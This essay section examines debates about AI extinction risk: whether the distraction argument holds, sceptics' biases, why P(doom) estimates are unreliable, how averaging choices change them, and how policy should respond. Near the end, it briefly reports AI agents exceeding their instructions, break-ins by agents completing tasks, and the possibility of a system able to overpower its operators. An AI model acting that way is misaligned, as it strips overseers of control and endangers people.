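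Seymour also makes the common complaint that the "extinction fantasy" draws attention away from damage AI is already doing. In a 2023 editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers, Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If this complaint were right, it would be a reason to talk less about extinction, but not to think extinction less likely.

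The complaint implies that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying more about extinction leaves less for biased algorithms or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The participants came from the US and the UK, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities. They saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to search for a convenient result afterwards.

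People who saw the catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Whatever they read, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. Hoes announced the result with a dismissive reference to "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* calls her wording obnoxious and points out that any bias she had was probably against the AI risk community.

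This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument. But reading a few headlines is different from following years of news coverage, and participants can easily say they are concerned about everything. The University of Zurich quotes Hoes as concluding only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Governments and foundations are different because they have fixed budgets and limited meeting time, so attention to extinction risk could displace work on present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave this possibility open, and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. It would help to know whether funding for research on AI bias fell when funding for research on extinction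 rose, or whether both grew as AI became more important.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* concedes that warnings about existential risk could distract from current harms when they are very abstract and openly play down those harms. It also identifies a risk when technology executives resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves. But it finds that companies have recently expressed plenty of public concern about immediate harms, because such harms can damage their brands.

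Talk of extinction may not be a very effective way to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that it has failed to produce lasting public engagement and that people respond more to threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, a company that wanted to hold the public's interest could choose a more effective message than human extinction.

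### The same questions for sceptics

People who dismiss the danger have interests too. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, LeCun, and Barnett and his co-authors all have companies that could lose a great deal if governments slowed AI down.

Interests within the industry also differ. Newcomer argues that Anthropic's support for regulation helps it recruit the best researchers, while a political fund backed by an OpenAI founder has been putting off OpenAI's staff. Companies can therefore benefit commercially from either warning about AI or reassuring people about it, so their financial interests don't show which position is right.

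Sceptics can be biased too, even though many have no stake in AI companies and some dislike them. Talking Points Memo, which is itself sceptical of the probabilities, noticed that most left-leaning critics had instantly disbelieved Coxon, as if his warning had to be another industry trick. It admits that this response came a little too easily. Researchers and campaigners who work on present harms also compete with the AI risk community for attention and funding, so they have a reason to find its fears exaggerated. As with the safety researchers, there is more evidence that this motive exists than that it changes anyone's views.

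Professional pride is even harder to measure. One of Field's participants dismissed a passage that projected AI progress from past trends, writing that "anyone with a scientific brain" knows you can't do that. The participant had a point, since trends do end, but scientists and engineers project trends all the time. The remark sounds more like a defence of professional identity than an argument. In the same survey, people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, with averages of 3.57 and 3.27 out of 5. Pride or pay might explain the difference, but so might industry workers' daily experience of how often AI systems fail.

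Most people would also rather not believe that a disaster is coming. Gowers admitted to avoiding the subject for fear of the duties it might bring. Trippenbach and colleagues mention two broader obstacles: the wish to avoid thinking about death and "exponential growth bias", the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. An ability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in the first year. Someone who expects the same absolute increase every year would predict 22 times the original level after three years, but the true figure is 512 times. Both obstacles could plausibly cause complacency, but Trippenbach and colleagues work on getting the public to engage with AI risk, so they have their own reason to treat doubt as a psychological problem. Exponential growth bias also doesn't describe someone who expects the doubling to stop.

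Selection affects sceptics as much as anyone. People who think AI will probably kill everyone are less likely to take a job making it more powerful, and more likely to leave if they do. When Coxon left Anthropic and Turner left Google DeepMind, the average level of worry at both companies probably fell a little, even though those who stayed had learned nothing new about the danger.

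## Whether extinction probabilities can be trusted or used

A reader can judge the estimates of 0.4% and 10% by where they come from, but not by the motives behind them, since people on both sides have motives. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly, argue that such estimates are guesswork and that governments should stop relying on them.

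### What a probability can rest on

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a different set of similar drivers might change the estimate by 20%, an error insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder to estimate this way. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so, but Tetlock points out that a forecaster could still look at failed negotiations, treaty withdrawals or forced currency changes. For extinction by AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of other animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and those are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

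A tested model can sometimes replace past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. No comparable model exists for AI. Some researchers have used rough guesses about the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, but those estimates have no bearing on whether people could control it.

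The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's judgement. We might trust a good forecaster who can't explain her estimate because she has been right before. But a record of predicting elections correctly wouldn't persuade anyone that she was right about aliens landing within a year, and Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is just as far from anything forecasters have practised on. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The forecasters' written reasons contained no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster, only the kind of speculation anybody might offer.

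Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, but they object to governments acting on those probabilities. They argue that if a state bans companies from releasing powerful models openly, it leaves people who would have benefited worse off, and it owes them reasons they can examine, which a 3% estimate from skilled forecasters doesn't provide.

Critics are right to doubt the final probability of extinction, but some of the steps leading to it have better support. Researchers can measure how fast AI is improving and how often AI agents exceed their instructions. The inference from those measurements to human extinction is less well supported.

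### Why the guesses spread so widely

*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous physicist titotal, describes a survey in which AI experts estimated the chance of human extinction within five years. Their answers ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

A guess at the probability of extinction from AI can be wildly wrong, because the true probability could be arbitrarily small. By contrast, someone who has no idea how many people live in Tanzania still knows that the answer is more than ten thousand and less than a few billion.

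Data often improve extinction estimates less than one would hope. Researchers have catalogued over 13,000 terrorist attacks, and the death tolls follow a regular curve. titotal extended that curve to the whole human population and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorist attack in the next fifty years, but advised readers not to take the estimate seriously. The recorded death tolls span about three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation adds seven more, so a slight downward bend in the curve would make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

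Modesty can also lead people to bad estimates. titotal imagines a man called Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes. When a friend asks how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to erupt in the next fifty years, Ed says 5%, because he feels it would be arrogant to be 99% sure it won't. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's answer is 700 times too high. Some of the researchers who gave AI Impacts an estimate of 5% may have reasoned the same way. But we can see Ed's mistake only because geologists have studied past eruptions, and there is no similar record to show whether 5% is too high for AI.

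Long chains of reasoning add further errors. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had imagined six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. He had probably treated the stages as unrelated, a mistake that can also make Carlsmith's total too low. Errors build up even when they are independent. If each of six estimates is typically too high or too low by a factor of two, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about 5.5.

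People also copy each other, so one prominent person's estimate of 5% can become the moderate position in a community. titotal also cites anchoring and several other biases, which push estimates in different directions. For example, a film about killer robots makes catastrophe easier to imagine, while expecting tomorrow to resemble today makes it harder. These biases explain why estimates vary, but not whether they are too high or too low. titotal concludes that the estimates confuse people more than they inform them.

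### What the replies rescue

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who gave up numbers would still make guesses, using words like "negligible" and "unlikely", which mean different things to different readers. The manager also praised forecasts for changing with the news. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45% by late January and reached 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February.

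Numerical estimates can also expose mistakes that a word like "tiny" would hide, including one in the reply itself. The reply's example is a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million. She sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise her estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of ending up at one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times her starting estimate.

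The Ukraine example is less helpful for extinction, because everyone found out within weeks whether the invasion forecast was any good. An estimate of extinction risk could respond sensibly to events and still be a hundred times too high all along. According to the reply, the exact figures matter less to policymakers than the warning signs and scenarios that forecasters identify, which partly concedes this point.

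Other readers pointed out that uncertainty also weakens the case against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can estimate the risk, but they also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make extinction more likely. It is hard to see how they could know that. They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. This is a reasonable rule for governments, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

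One reader asked what we should do if we had reliable but vague news that aliens would arrive in twenty years. We would have no reference class or model for estimating the risk, but no sensible government would ignore the news. The comparison assumes that the aliens will arrive, while many sceptics doubt that superhuman AI will. It still shows that lacking a method for estimating a risk is a poor reason to do nothing about it.

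Narayanan and Kapoor are still right about their central point, that no estimate of extinction risk is based on a frequency, a tested model or a relevant track record, so nobody should quote 3% as a measurement. Their opposition to restrictions needs a separate argument about what restrictions would do.

### How many events it would take to tell forecasters apart

Suppose one forecaster gives each of many comparable, independent disasters a 0.4% chance, and another gives each a 3% chance. Every time a disaster fails to happen, the odds favouring the first forecaster over the second are multiplied by 0.996 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.027, because she gave that result a probability of 99.6% and he gave it 97%. If the odds start out even, it takes 114 such results in a row to reach 20 to 1.

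A single disaster would undo much of that, because he thought it 7.5 times as likely as she did. With one disaster in the series, it would take 190 uneventful cases for the odds to reach 20 to 1 in her favor. For human extinction there is only one case, and humanity's survival to 2100 would move the odds between these two forecasters by less than 3%.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a harder test, in which two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. The events' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. They calculate that we would need around a trillion events to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scores better on the Brier score. We would need around a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened.

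Those enormous numbers come largely from assuming that the two forecasters answer different questions, so that chance differences between the questions hide the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, a similar approximation gives roughly 100,000 questions under either score. Only one in a hundred of those would concern an event with a probability below 1%, so a test made up entirely of such events would need about 1,000. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call overestimates of rare events undetectable, but they are right about AI extinction, for which nobody can collect even 114 comparable events.

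They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 0% and turns out to be wrong receives an infinite penalty, so someone who is unsure has a reason to choose a number near the top of her range. Say she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. Her best answer is the average, 0.37%, which is well above the middle value of 0.1%. If she is right about the three possibilities, the event would happen 0.37% of the time, so her answer isn't an exaggeration.

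### Averages that disagree

When a group's estimates differ by factors of a hundred, the choice of average matters a great deal. If five people put the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, their median is 5% and their mean is 13.2%.

Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. They convert the five probabilities into odds, multiply them together, take the fifth root and convert the result back into a probability. The odds here are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.111 and 1. Their geometric mean is 0.036, which is a probability of about 3.5%.

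| Five estimates | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 5% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
| The lowest becomes 0.0001% | 5% | 13.2% | 0.9% |
| The highest becomes 90% | 5% | 21.2% | 5.3% |

One very confident sceptic can cut the geometric mean to a quarter of its value while barely changing the arithmetic mean. A headline could give this group's estimate of the risk as 3.5%, 5% or 13%, and each figure would be arithmetically correct.

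There are decent arguments for using the geometric mean when the five numbers come from five equally good forecasters, because when the risks are small it treats a tenfold disagreement the same in either direction. But it is the wrong average for one person who is unsure which of several risks she faces. One well-known estimate is low mostly because it confuses these two uses.

### "Dissolving AI Risk"

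Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, argued in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that the AI risk community had misinterpreted its own opinions. Bates entered the essay in a contest where the Future Fund, a foundation interested in AI risk, invited people to change its mind. Bates asked 42 people from the AI risk community how likely each of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's premises was, assuming that somebody builds artificial general intelligence. The typical answers were 97%, 73%, 63%, 85%, 57% and 87%, which multiply to 18.7%.

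Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. One very low answer makes the product low however high the others are, because no answer can exceed 100%. About half the simulations therefore gave a risk below 3%. The geometric mean of odds across the simulations was 1.6%, which Bates presented as the community's best guess after accounting for its uncertainty.

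The method comes from a paper on why we see no aliens. Suppose God flipped a coin and made ten billion other civilisations if it landed heads and none if tails. The expected number is five billion, but we shouldn't be surprised to see none, because the coin may have landed tails. The average is a bad guide because the question is whether any aliens exist.

For AI, the probability that a catastrophe happens is the average over the possible levels of risk. If a coin decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the risk before anyone sees the coin is 18%. Bates's own results show the problem with the 1.6% figure. In around 5% of the simulations, the risk was 50% or more. If the simulations represent how likely each level of risk is, those alone contribute at least 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%, so the total can't be 1.6%. The ordinary mean of all the simulations was about 9.7%.

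Readers found other weaknesses:

- Almost every respondent thought the risk was higher than 1.6%. Asked directly, they gave a typical figure of 23%, which makes 1.6% an odd summary of what they believe.
- A few very low answers had a lot of influence. When Bates removed the lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the result rose to around 7%.
- The simulations mixed answers from different people, as though someone's view of one step had no connection with her view of the next.

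The simulations also added less than they seemed to, because readers could have estimated the ordinary mean without them. When a computer picks the answers independently, the mean of the products must be close to the product of the six means. The 18.7% was higher only because Bates used the geometric mean of odds for each step.

Bates accepted that people could argue about the choice of average, but said the real point, which is a good one, was the spread of possible risks. In a discussion of the essay, Bates compared the problem to buying a house in a neighbourhood where a bad electrician called Smith once worked. A house that Smith wired has a 50% chance of fire each year, and any other house has a 1% chance. Suppose Smith wired a fifth of the houses. A buyer who doesn't know who wired hers faces a risk of 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1% = 10.8%. An insurer who based premiums on the geometric mean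 of odds, about 2.5%, would soon go broke, because a hundred such houses would have about eleven fires in the first year. The buyer also needs to know who did the wiring, because the actual risk for her house is either 50% or 1%, and knowing which would tell her whether to replace the wiring.

### What a policy decision needs

A government needs an accurate estimate of extinction risk only if the right decision differs across the range of estimates it takes seriously.

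Here are three hypothetical policies, with the expected value of the lives each would save at three levels of extinction risk. The calculation covers the 8.2 billion people now alive and values each life at $1 million, far less than the figure American regulators use.

| Policy | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Value if the risk is 0.1% | Value if it is 1% | Value if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
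| Testing and monitoring | $20 billion | 1% | $82 billion | $820 billion | $8.2 trillion |
| Strict licensing | $1 trillion | 5% | $410 billion | $4.1 trillion | $41 trillion |
| A worldwide pause | $20 trillion | 10% | $820 billion | $8.2 trillion | $82 trillion |

Testing is worth its cost in every column of the table. Licensing is worth its cost if the risk is above about 0.24%, and the pause if it is above about 2.4%. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Both estimates therefore support testing and licensing, but only the experts' estimate supports the pause.

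The costs and effects are made up, but two lessons don't depend on the exact figures. A cheap policy can be worth adopting across a very wide range of risk, and whether an expensive one is worthwhile can depend more on its effect than on the size of the danger. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a pause would remove a tenth of the risk and a 40% chance that it would add a tenth, perhaps because careless developers would ignore it and take the lead. On average, the pause removes only 2% of the risk, and it isn't worth $20 trillion unless the risk is above about 12%. A government considering a pause should probably put more effort into finding out what a pause would do than into deciding whether the risk is 3% or 10%.

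Sarma and colleagues make a similar complaint about forecasts in general. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether anything she does would change that. A P(doom) is especially unhelpful here because it usually includes a guess about how people will respond. A forecaster may say 1% because she expects governments to impose strict rules. If governments decided not to impose them because her estimate was so low, the estimate would no longer be right.

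People also read the same number in different ways. While chairing the US Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan called herself an optimist about technology because her P(doom) was only 15%. Yet at 15%, all three invented policies would be worth their cost, including the pause if it works as the table assumes.

Counting future generations would make the decision look easier than it is, because if extinction also prevents trillions of people from being born, almost any policy that might reduce the risk would seem justified, however small the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. They prefer policies that do some good even if the risk from AI is negligible.

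Sarma and colleagues wrote about when advanced AI will arrive rather than about extinction, but they looked for similar policies, ones that make sense whether it arrives soon or not. These include building technical expertise inside government, evaluating AI systems, tracking how fast AI is improving, and creating forums where countries can coordinate. They compare this to defence planning, in which officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Strict near-term safety requirements, by contrast, make sense only if powerful AI is coming soon. They could favour large companies over small ones, hold back open models and discourage research without anyone noticing the loss.

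### If the answers come too late

In October 2026 Irving argued in *TIME* that we won't know the answers to AI's most important questions until it is too late. If so, a plan to wait for better evidence before acting could fail even if the research is excellent, although waiting is attractive when a policy is expensive and the risk is unclear.

Whether the government should wait to learn the true risk before starting the invented pause depends on how likely the answer is to arrive in time. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, and the pause would remove a tenth of it either way. Pausing at once would bring a net gain of $62 trillion if the risk is high and a net loss of about $19 trillion if it is low, for an average gain of about $21 trillion. A government that learned the true risk in time would pause only if it was high, for an average gain of $31 trillion, so waiting is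 better if the answer is sure to arrive in time. But if the risk is high and the answer comes too late, the government gains nothing. If a high risk has more than about a 31% chance of being discovered too late, pausing without knowing is better.

Irving needs better evidence less than most people do, because every policy in the table is worth adopting even at 10%, the bottom of his range. Narrowing that range wouldn't change his decision unless he came to doubt that the policies would work. Better evidence is most needed by people whose own estimates range from well below 1% to several per cent.

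People learned a good deal from the break-ins of summer 2026 about what AI agents will do to complete a task, and they learned it while they could still shut the agents down. Nobody yet knows whether safety methods that work on such agents will work on a system able to overpower the people running it. Smaller tests could give partial answers, but a full answer might require building such a system.

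Governments can reduce the delay between evidence and action by deciding in advance what would make them reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI that completes weeks-long software projects on its own or does more than half of AI research. They warn against treating such signs as automatic triggers, partly because people rarely agree on what a milestone means once AI reaches it. AI systems have already passed professional exams and become too capable for tests that researchers expected to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy much.
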